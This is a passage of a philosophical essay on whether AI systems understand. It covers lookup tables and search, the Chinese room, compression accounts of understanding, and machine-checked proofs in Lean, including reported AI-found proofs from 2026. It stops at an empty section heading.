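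The argument also does not identify the compact process. Block proposed a smaller machine that would combine a few stored trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts that such a machine could pass the Turing test. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he considers a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall it. A pure table needs a separate tree for every name. A programmer would rather use one tree with a slot to store the name, but adding the slot is already a small departure from a pure table. McDermott estimates that the full table for an hour of conversation has about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, and he thinks that anyone who shrank it to a practical size would have had to solve the ordinary problems of AI research.

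### Could the table be intelligent after all?

McDermott also challenges the verdict that the table is as stupid as a toaster. He argues that if a team of writers composed its entries, the judge is really talking to the writers after a delay. The writers could start by preparing a reply to every possible next remark, then stay two remarks ahead, then three, until they had the whole hour ready in advance. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the writers, so he would disqualify the table for cheating. Block's partial answer is that the writers never hear the question, unlike someone at the other end of a two-way radio. He adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

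McDermott then proposes another origin for the look-up table. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to converse as she would. (If no such program is possible, he says, there is nothing left to argue about.) The program will run for only an hour. A compiler, which is software that rewrites a program into an equivalent one, adds a branch for every remark the judge could make, then works out and stores the program's reply on each branch. It repeats this for each later remark until the whole hour is covered. No step changes what the program would say, and the last step leaves a look-up table. He sees no plausible step at which the intelligence could have disappeared.

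EQUATION, the program that calculates how far an object falls, can go through the same process. If its users will only ever enter whole numbers of seconds from 1 to 10, a compiler can run the formula ten times, store the ten distances and delete the formula. Within that range nobody could tell the difference. But the last stage can still differ from the first when each step is small. A man who loses his hairs one at a time still ends up bald. Each step also moves work from the conversation to the preparation. To compile the conversation table, somebody has to compute Aunt Bertha's response to every possible remark, and a defender of Block can say that all the thinking happened then.

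A table of ten distances computed by EQUATION deserves as much trust, within its range, as EQUATION itself, so a table's origin matters to an overseer. Unlike EQUATION, the table can't adapt to a new value of g, because it has no input for g.

### Search and Deep Blue

A lookup table needs a vast memory but almost no computation for each reply, while search needs the opposite. The Nim search program is short, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. Shieber's limit applies to storage, so it doesn't rule out search.

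Time also limits exhaustive search. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ candidate replies a second would try about 4 × 10²¹ in an hour. If each word had ten possible continuations, that would cover every reply of up to 21 words. A search-based system that writes good replies longer than that must skip nearly all the candidates, so something in it has to determine which ones to skip.

A search program can skip some possibilities without any insight into the subject. Suppose that each chess player has 35 legal moves at every turn. To look eight moves ahead, four for each side, a program would have to examine 35⁸ lines of play, or about two trillion. But once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it examines moves in the most favourable order, this shortcut reduces the total to about three million. The number of lines still grows exponentially with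 depth, but the program can look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time.

IBM's Deep Blue combined this shortcut with special hardware and examined about 200 million positions a second. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its evaluation function used thousands of features of chess positions, and IBM's engineers tuned it with help from grandmasters.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already argued that such programs lacked "zeroing in", the ability to see which part of the board matters. They relied instead on "counting out", which means working through moves and replies one by one. A strong player first notices that a rook is undefended, then counts only the lines that might exploit it. On this view, Deep Blue had to search 200 million positions a second because it could not zero in. Dreyfus was too pessimistic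 about how far counting out would get in chess, but his description of the difference between the two methods can still be right.

An exhaustive search of two-heap Nim can label every position as won or lost without representing the rule that the lost positions are those with equal heaps. It finds the right move but produces no reason for it. People who think that understanding means grasping such reasons will say that the search is a substitute for understanding.

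There is a good case on the other side. A search program works out what would happen if it made a certain move and the opponent made a certain reply, and its answers are correct within the rules of the game. People do the same when they calculate. McDermott observes that a game program can discover a forced win deeper than its programmer could ever have seen, so the discovery can't have been the programmer's. By Block's own standard, this distinguishes Deep Blue from his table, for which somebody wrote down even the cleverest pun beforehand. Block thought the richness missing from the table might consist of abstract principles of problem solving, and looking ahead and comparing outcomes is one such principle.

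The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this against Block, suggesting that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by means that avoid such an explosion. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on inner processes, and that the condition is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until it finishes the task, a cleverly reduced table might count as intelligent. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not count, since human thinking may also work only because the problems are short enough.

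Exponential growth is therefore a poor way to distinguish search from understanding. Dreyfus's contrast works better, but it is a matter of degree. Deep Blue's evaluation function already picked out some important features of a position without search, and the networks in programs modelled on AlphaZero do more of this.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published a more sweeping argument in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room, receiving questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. A book of rules tells him which Chinese symbols to send back in response to which shapes. The rules are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their shape and has "only a syntax but no semantics" (quoted in Nonzero's *Yes,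 AIs ‘understand’ things*).

Block's example counts against only one very simple kind of program and leaves open that a richer one might think. Searle's counts equally against every program, so it can't help an overseer choose between systems such as LOOK-UP and EQUATION, which are both programs.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the book. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and would still know no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the system would then be running inside him without being identical to him. McDermott regards the whole argument as misplaced anthropomorphism, in which Searle imagines a person doing the job of one component of a computer and then judges what the computer understands by what that person would understand.

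In a recent response, *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that the Chinese room story persuades people because of two features that modern language models lack. Someone else wrote the room's rules, and those rules treat each symbol as an isolated shape. A language model learns from data and gives each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nonzero illustrates this with two dimensions, deadliness and speed, placing a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distances between these points carry information, since the rattlesnake is nearer to the scorpion than to the tiger. Kim also cites evidence that models trained on pictures and models trained on text tend to place the same things near one another, which would be surprising if the positions were arbitrary.

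The other feature is that the man in the room can't tell whether a question is about emotions or geography. In experiments at the AI company Anthropic, a researcher inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as ships, into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The most capable model in the study named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, and random patterns did not have the same effect. Kim treats this as limited access to inner states and does not conclude that the models understand. He proposes splitting the question into three: how much of the world's structure a system captures, how far it can report on its own states, and whether it has any experience.

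Searle could reply that a trained network is still a program, and that a clerk with enough time could do its arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. Kim accepts that the formal argument may survive and claims only that the picture behind it is no longer convincing. The book the clerk follows has changed. A book that listed a reply to every conversation would not fit in the universe, but the numbers that make up a language model fit on ordinary computer disks, so they must contain something far shorter than the list.

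## The view that understanding is compression

On the compression view, to understand data is to have a short description of it, so the thing to look for is how much less space a language model takes up than a list of conversations.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin treats a scientific theory as a computer program whose output is the observations. In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity and irreducibility*, Chaitin (2002) defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression", meaning that a theory explains many facts from few assumptions. Any data can be produced by a program that simply contains and prints them, so a theory as long as its data explains nothing. When no substantially shorter program produces the data, Chaitin (2003) calls the data random and incomprehensible.

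Dennett applied a similar test to patterns in *Real Patterns* (1991). He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid on which each square switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A five-square shape called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, without applying the rule to every square 400 times. The prediction fails if another shape gets in the way, but the saving in work is often worth the risk.

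### Wilkenfeld's account

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) turned the idea into a definition of understanding. He starts with examples from logic. A student who has crammed for an exam may be able to write out a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that Wilkenfeld has never memorised, but Wilkenfeld can rebuild it from some basic facts, rules and rules of thumb that he remembers. A fellow graduate student of his once memorised an entire proof that a system of logic was sound, to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one line in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas a logician would have worked the line out.

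Yudkowsky used the ability to regenerate knowledge as a test, but Wilkenfeld defines understanding as that ability. On his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. Usefulness depends on the context, so knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help a logic student. The person also needs some idea of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld adds that the description must not generate too much that is false. Otherwise a contradiction would be the best description of anything, because classical logic lets one derive every statement from it.

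One objection is that some understanding seems to involve no compression. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, and there is nothing to unpack in that one fact. He replies that his spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can explain why they overrun and how he probably felt, and so understands his lateness better. A comparative definition can still allow that his daughter understands a little.

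### Measuring the length of a description

Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length, a method from statistics. It selects the hypothesis H that gives the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state whatever the rule gets wrong or leaves open about the data D. The rule compresses the data only if this total is less than L(D), the cost of listing the data outright.

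Suppose a physicist measures how far an object has fallen at 1,000 known times and records each distance in 20 bits, for a total of 20,000 bits. A 200-bit formula predicts the distances so closely that a 3-bit correction to each prediction gives the recorded value. The formula and its corrections take 200 + 3,000 = 3,200 bits, less than a sixth of the original.

A more elaborate formula might take 2,000 bits and need corrections of 2 bits per measurement. For 1,000 measurements its total is 4,000 bits, so the extra terms add more bits than they save. With more than 1,800 measurements the elaborate formula gives the shorter total, and its extra terms have improved so many predictions that they probably describe something real. With only ten measurements neither formula saves any bits, since the list takes 200 and the simple formula with its corrections takes 230. The method therefore justifies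 more complicated rules as the amount of data grows.

### Why predicting text compresses it

Developers train a language model by showing it text and adjusting its numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains why this amounts to compressing the text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record it. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Arithmetic coding can encode a long text to within a couple of bits of the ideal total. To recover the text, the receiver runs the same model to get the same probabilities and uses the bits to identify each token. The error that training reduces, known as cross-entropy, is the average number of bits per token, so improving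 the model's predictions is the same as improving its compression.

These bits cover only L(D | H), and the receiver also needs the model. A 16-gigabyte model can't save space on a one-gigabyte file, however well it predicts the contents. But the sender can transmit the training program instead of the trained model. The receiver then starts with the same untrained network, decodes the first batch of text with it, trains it on that batch as the sender did, and uses the improved network to decode the next batch. The full message is a fairly short program plus the bits needed to encode each batch before the network trained on it. A network that only memorised its text would save almost no bits this way, since memorising one passage doesn't help to predict a different one.

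If understanding is compression, then ordinary training pushes a language model towards understanding, and its error on new text measures its progress. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, make a related claim about deep learning in general. They treat compression as the common principle behind many ways of learning from data, and interpret a network's layers as successive steps towards a more compressed representation. They call the result "memory", or empirical knowledge.

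But an average over all text is a poor guide to any particular subject. In a 500-token medical report, only one token might depend on getting the diagnosis right. A model that assigns the correct token a very low probability needs perhaps 10 extra bits to encode it, which raises the average over the report by only 0.02 bits per token. Text also contains people's mistakes. Freeborn therefore separates whether a model understands language from whether this gives it an understanding of what the language describes. Wilkenfeld does not make the claim about language models, because he treats understanding as a state of persons.

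### Freeborn's conditions

Freeborn, whose account is designed to cover machines, holds that understanding requires compression but that compression is not enough. On his account, a system systematically understands some property of a target, such as the distance an object falls, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as a model of some aspect of the target. The model may simplify, provided that it is good enough for its purpose.
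2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target. In EQUATION, t stands for seconds since release and the output stands for metres fallen.
4. The system can use the model to derive at least approximate facts about the property.

The links have to be in place before anyone uses the system and have to operate automatically. Otherwise a generous user could reinterpret each wrong answer until it came out right. The fourth condition excludes a similar kind of generosity. A researcher who extracts information from a network with special instruments shows that the information is there, but not that the system can use it.

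Freeborn proposes testing for memorising by changing things that should make no difference. If the task is to identify the animal in a photograph, an examiner could change the lighting or the background and see whether the answer stays the same. The wider the range of these changes a system can withstand, the more it understands.

Compression is not enough for understanding, because a system can compress a pattern that holds only in its sample, as the pneumonia models did when they picked up on which hospital an image came from. Suppose such a model is trained on 500 X-rays from a hospital where 90% of the patients have pneumonia and 500 from a hospital where 10% do. Recording the 1,000 diagnoses outright takes 1,000 bits. A model that recognises only the hospital can encode them in about 470 bits, plus a short rule. Now suppose that a third hospital uses the same scanners as the first, so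 the model classes its X-rays as coming from the first, but only half its patients have pneumonia. The same code needs about 1.74 bits per diagnosis there, more than the one bit needed to record each diagnosis outright. Freeborn says that a system relying on such a shortcut has compressed noise instead of signal.

### What Freeborn's networks learned

Freeborn applies the account to four small cases. In one, he trained a network with 4,481 parameters on 262,144 points in space, each labelled with the value of a formula that equals zero on the surface of a ring doughnut. The training data contained no explicit information about holes. He then reconstructed the surface where the trained network's output was zero and found a single closed surface with exactly one hole. The surface was made of flat facets, so the network had not found the original formula, but the facets formed the right overall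 shape. Freeborn calls this structural understanding, because relations within the model match relations in the target.

This case does not clearly meet Freeborn's fourth condition. The network returns only a number for each point, and a separate program has to extract the surface and work out how many holes it has. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only the investigator's tool, the system has not derived anything about holes.

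In another case, Freeborn imagines that an inventor had given Kepler's employer, the Emperor Rudolf II, a mechanical neural network. Freeborn trains two versions of it on a small set of Brahe's observations of Mars. The simpler version fits curves to the planet's position in the sky on different dates. It predicts positions between those dates and captures the planet's periodic backward loops, but nothing in it corresponds to the shape of an orbit. The other version has an elliptical orbit around the Sun built in, and training adjusts a few quantities to fit the observations. It gives a period of 687.05 days (the modern figure is about 687) and an eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle, of 0.096 (the modern figure is 0.093).

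The elliptical version comes much closer to what Kepler understood, but Freeborn gave it the ellipse, and choosing the ellipse was Kepler's decisive step. Freeborn admits that the designer may deserve part of the credit, and points out that Kepler himself considered only a limited range of curves. The comparison is useful to an overseer either way, because both versions learned from the same observations, and how the designer set up the problem determined whether the result included anything about orbits.

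In the other two cases, designers gave the networks less help. One network memorised sums in a simple kind of arithmetic and, after much more training, learned a general rule. The other learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded the position of the pieces, and that altering this activity changed the predicted moves accordingly. Freeborn concludes that the network has a model of the board and uses it.

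### Fractured understanding

Newton's laws cover cannonballs and planets with a few explicit principles. Freeborn thinks that neural networks seldom reach this ideal, although they often understand something. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, their understanding is typically a patchwork of rules that each work in some places. The network's internal variables rarely match the ones a scientist would choose, and it may mix several together so that nobody can separate or reuse them. A small change to an input can cause a different rule to apply. Some of the rules may also rely on clues that happen to work in the training data.

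For example, Nikankin and colleagues, whom Freeborn cites, found in 2025 that the language models they studied did arithmetic using many rules of thumb, each of which worked for some numbers. The models had neither memorised sums nor learned the general method.

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchworks. Large networks are flexible enough to fit data this way. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it tends to find local fixes before general principles. Once the errors are small, little in ordinary training rewards a network for reorganising what it has learned. Designers can add some pressure towards simplicity, for instance by penalising large internal numbers.

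A patchwork makes past scores less informative. Each correct answer from EQUATION is evidence for the formula that produces all its answers, but a correct answer from a patchwork supports mainly the patch that produced it. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part does not support the rest, and Freeborn applies the term to networks of this kind. An overseer of such a network would have to test each patch separately, without knowing where one ends and the next begins.

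Human understanding can be fractured too. A physicist who catches a ball does not solve Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. So Freeborn does not treat fragmentation as proof that a system lacks understanding. His hypothesis is hard to test as it stands, because he allows that some networks find unified rules and does not estimate how many. His four cases are mostly successes, and the evidence for fragmentation comes largely from other people's studies.

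### Finding short descriptions by search

A short description is useful only to someone who can find it. No general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so any practical system has to look for a good one imperfectly. Neural networks do this by gradually adjusting their weights. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system Case and Danger built in 2026 that uses explicit search and contains no neural network.

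They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AlexNot generates small programs and scores each one by its complexity and its errors, much as minimum description length does. If every second grid is a mirror image of the first, an instruction to reflect the grid is far shorter than a list of coloured squares, and it also solves the new grid. The search is evolutionary, so AlexNot builds new variants from the better programs, and pattern-matchers based on simple notions such as movement and counting guide what it tries. It keeps a range of plausible programs, all of which a person can read.

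AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of that set as 120 tasks, so AlexNot solved 16. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent. Case and Danger compare this result with the top three contest entries of 2025, which had similar scores and cost over 5,000 times as much, although they were tested on a different, private set of tasks. AlexNot combined with the neural system that won that year's contest scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Systems built on large language models have solved nearly all of the public tasks, so AlexNot is interesting mainly for its low cost and readable rules.

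A variant called AlexNot-ODE looks for differential equations, which state how fast a quantity changes. It recovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements. Its output is close to what Chaitin means by a theory, because it is a short formula that a scientist can examine and apply to new cases.

A puzzle can be compressed without explicit search. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, which trains a fresh network on a single puzzle, with no other training data, and aims for the shortest program that would print the puzzle and its solution. It gradually adjusts the network instead of searching through candidate programs. The paper reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation set of the earlier ARC-AGI-1, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. Large language models can also produce compact descriptions.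 In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes the organisation behind the puzzles as saying that this OpenAI model creates a "dense compact symbolic world model" of unfamiliar games, and adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

Search and understanding are therefore compatible on the compression view. Search is a way of looking for a rule, and on this view the rule's quality depends on its length and accuracy, however long the search took. AlexNot may try a great many programs before it finds "reflect the grid", but it can then apply that program to any further grid without searching again. The Nim search program produces no rule, so it always has to search.

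### Compression without a grasp of the subject

Critics object that if compression were understanding, the file compressor gzip would understand novels. Gzip shrinks a novel without grasping the plot, by replacing each repeated string of characters with a pointer to an earlier occurrence and giving common symbols shorter codes.

Defenders of this view can reply that understanding comes in degrees, and that gzip understands a little about English spelling but nothing about the story. Gzip exploits repeated strings, while a good language model also exploits grammar and subject matter, so it compresses the same text much further.

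Wilkenfeld instead concedes that a person who noticed a run of similar symbols in a proof, and memorised the rest by brute force, would not understand the proof any better. But he thinks that people can rarely store proofs that way, and that the kinds of compression they do find useful generally bring understanding. This defence relies on the limits of human memory, which computers do not share. Applying the view to machines therefore requires an added condition about what the short description can do. Freeborn's fourth condition would work, since gzip can restore the novel but can't derive anything about its characters. *Compressing Graphs* offers another possible repair. It treats the content of understanding as a compressible graph, so the links between items matter as well as the length of the description.

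### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language used. In a language where the letter K stands for Brahe's entire catalogue, the catalogue can be described in one letter.

Defenders answer that the definition of K counts toward the length of the description. The shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages, and that program doesn't grow with the amount of data. Wilkenfeld therefore says that the choice of language doesn't matter much if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough.

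The second condition is important because a translator that takes 5,000 bits could easily change which description of the physicist's 1,000 measurements is shortest, since the best one took 3,200. With a million measurements, the corrections alone take 3 million bits, so the translator hardly matters. A grid puzzle supplies only a handful of examples, so the language matters a great deal, and Case and Danger count it among AlexNot's built-in preferences for simplicity. When a system succeeds on so little data, part of the credit belongs to whoever chose a language in which the right rules are short.

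### Summaries that miss the cause

A short summary of past data can also be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose that, in Woodward's barometer example, storms come on 20% of days and follow 80% of low readings. "Low readings go with storms" is a brief and useful summary of the record. But if someone pushes the needle down on a day chosen at random, the chance of a storm is still 20%. In the notation that Freeborn borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | low reading) is 0.8, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.2. A longer description that includes the air pressure gives both probabilities correctly, but it may save no bits in encoding the record if nobody has ever touched the needle.

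The best reply is to compress more varied data. Once the record includes enough days on which someone moved the needle by hand, the summary based on readings needs an exception for those days. The causal account, based on air pressure, covers them without a new rule, so it becomes the shorter description. Freeborn mentions research on finding causal structure by looking for relationships that hold across different datasets and experiments, but leaves a causal version of his own account for later work.

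This reply helps only where someone has intervened and recorded the results. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a compact summary of hospital records may associate a helpful drug with death. A system trained on those records could predict them very well and still give bad advice about whom to treat. Data from a randomized trial of the drug would expose the mistake, but more records of the same kind would not.

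## The view that checking results makes understanding unnecessary

A randomised trial tests whether a drug works, however the drug was found. A chemist may have designed it from a theory of the disease, or a program may have picked it out of a million molecules. If patients who took it did clearly better than patients who did not, doctors can prescribe it. The fourth view applies the same reasoning to AI systems in general. An overseer has to decide whether to rely on a particular answer. A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer, can settle that without a theory of understanding.

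On the other three views, the overseer must infer from test answers, inner workings or a short description how the system will handle a case that nobody has tried. Such inferences can fail, as they did for the pneumonia models that recognised the hospital. Someone who checks each answer before using it doesn't need to make that inference, interpret the system or know its training data. Understanding also doesn't prevent slips, which experts often make.

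### Finding and checking

The view is most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. To find them, one can divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on, up to the twenty-third prime, 83, which divides it exactly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For the product of two 300-digit primes, the same method could need about 10²⁹⁷ divisions, while a laptop would still do the multiplication in well under a second. Whoever receives the two factors can ignore how the sender found them.

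Checking the falling-body programs' results does not save work in the same way. The obvious way to check a distance for 2.5 seconds is to drop something and measure how far it falls in that time, which gives the answer without the program. Chess has claims of both kinds. A person can confirm a mate in two by going through the opponent's replies, but the only general way to check that a quiet move is the best on the board is to run another search.

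### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics suits the view best, because logicians worked out about a century ago what a mechanically checkable proof is. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition due to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements in which every statement either is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B", which together yield B. For example:

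1. A (axiom)
2. A implies B (axiom)
3. B (from lines 1 and 2)
4. B implies C (axiom)
5. C (from lines 3 and 4)

A checker tests whether each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from two earlier lines. The clerk in Searle's room could do this without knowing what A, B and C mean. For a proof of 100 lines, even an inefficient checker needs at most about 330,000 comparisons. But if a writer has 20 choices for each line, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible lists of that length, and hardly any prove anything interesting.

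Mathematicians almost never write proofs in this form, because the details would obscure the argument. Proof assistants supply the details. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib, a large library of formalised mathematics, as the main reason to use Lean.

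An example on Lean's website proves that every whole number n above 1 has a prime factor. Either n is prime, and is its own prime factor, or some k between 1 and n divides it. In the second case, k has a prime factor p by the same theorem, and p also divides n. The author types a few short commands, and Lean expands them into elementary steps. The proof can apply the theorem to k only because k is smaller than n, so the chain of numbers has to end. Without that condition, the argument could be circular, and Lean would reject it.

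A small component called the kernel has to accept every step of a proof. An error in the software that proposed the steps can't produce a false theorem unless the kernel also has a fault. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that users also export important proofs to independently written checkers, hoping that a bug in one will be absent from the others.

### Two proofs of late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. If true, it limits as tightly as possible how far the number of primes below a given size can depart from the expected number. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's language model, Claude. The announcement was a four-page note, and the proof itself existed only as Lean code (Maier, 2026,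 *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The code runs to 17 million lines, and Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, observes that no human has read it. Alpöge estimates that it would fill over 250,000 pages if written out for people. A mathematician reading ten pages an hour would need more than 12 years of full-time work to finish.

The check of the proof took a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the software's maintainers certified that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms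 and that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which they depend.

The other proof is short enough to read. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace, because the rotation keeps every point of the line on the line. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) states that in finitely many dimensions every linear transformation with complex numbers leaves some line invariant. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, a space that still has lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

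On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that constructs a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The Lean version of the proof is 3,753 lines long. Go Check Yourself rebuilt it, ran it through three proof-checking kernels and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, as described in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the 1980s for a wider class of spaces, where the problem is easier. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction.

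An overseer can conclude that both results are true, and the length of the Riemann proof barely weakens that conclusion. A checked theorem can also show that other work is wrong. Two 2023 papers argued that every transformation on a Hilbert space has such a subspace. The new theorem contradicts both, so an overseer can know that each contains a mistake without finding it. Readers of the five pages also get a reason for the result that they can follow and adapt, which the Riemann archive doesn't yet offer. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements that it did not prove.

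We can learn less from the proofs about the system that found them. Claude can't have retrieved the Riemann proof from storage, because nobody had one. Blind search can't have found it either, since even a hundred-line proof allows far too many combinations to try. Pagel compares such systems to a research team that proposes a strategy, splits it into smaller claims, tries many approaches in parallel and abandons dead ends. This is a search guided by something that has become very good at choosing what to try.

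We can't tell from the archive how much of that skill was Claude's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. The archive also doesn't record failures. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt on the hypothesis by a research version of Claude, which did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

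The five-page paper does not necessarily reflect more understanding than the 17 million lines. Anthropic's researchers improved the paper's presentation, and a search can end in something short, such as AlexNot's puzzle rules. The length of the first Lean proof is also poor evidence of how well Claude grasped the subject, because a much shorter one may follow. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same Riemann theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

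### Whether a proof has to give insight

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the Riemann archive lacks something a proof should have. In their view, proofs should be intelligible, mathematicians should be able to share them, and they should give people insight. For most of history, they point out, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A reader who follows a proof also has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, whereas someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted it is trusting the software and the people who ran it.

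A defender of checking can accept that insight is one of the aims of mathematics and still deny that reliability requires it. For example, a programmer may need to know whether a 100-digit number is prime. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers, is true, about 106,000 quick calculations are guaranteed to settle the question. Understanding why the hypothesis is true would not make the test more reliable.

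Intelligible proofs are not obviously more reliable either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading it for months, and that within about eight hours other readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that people make such mistakes and describe the effective but slow social practices mathematicians use to catch them.

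Mathematicians disagree about the aims of mathematics. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that it exists to advance public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but preferred the understanding they would gain from years of experiments. The comparison is strongest against people who would ban AI from certain problems, but De Toffoli and Duede's argument doesn't require such a ban. Juhász still wants proofs that people can read, so that others can study and extend the techniques.

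Najib Idrissi takes the other side in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He says that if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but he wouldn't be satisfied or consider the work done until he knew what made the answer true. But he also says that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value by itself, so he and Juhász differ mainly in what they most want from mathematics. Neither gives an overseer a reason to doubt a theorem that has passed a sound check.

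### Answers that no checker covers

Most of what people ask of AI systems has no checker like Lean. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sums up the approach as the idea that knowing something roughly means constructing an object that a verifier accepts, and notes that this works only in fields that have evaluators. Proofs, algorithms and code are among them. No program can check a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof. A doctor can wait to see how the patient does, but that check comes too late to help the patient.

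Many fields have partial checkers. Code that passes a thousand tests may still fail on the next input. People also ask one AI model to judge another's work. If two judges each miss a tenth of all errors, one error in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same errors. Idrissi asks two or three models to criticize promising arguments and finds their objections useful, but he does not count their agreement as independent confirmation because their errors are related.

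An overseer may be unable to run even a sound checker. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London to look at it. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his computer ran out of memory, and that he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer without such help has to rely on someone else's report that the check succeeded.

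### Checking the wrong statement

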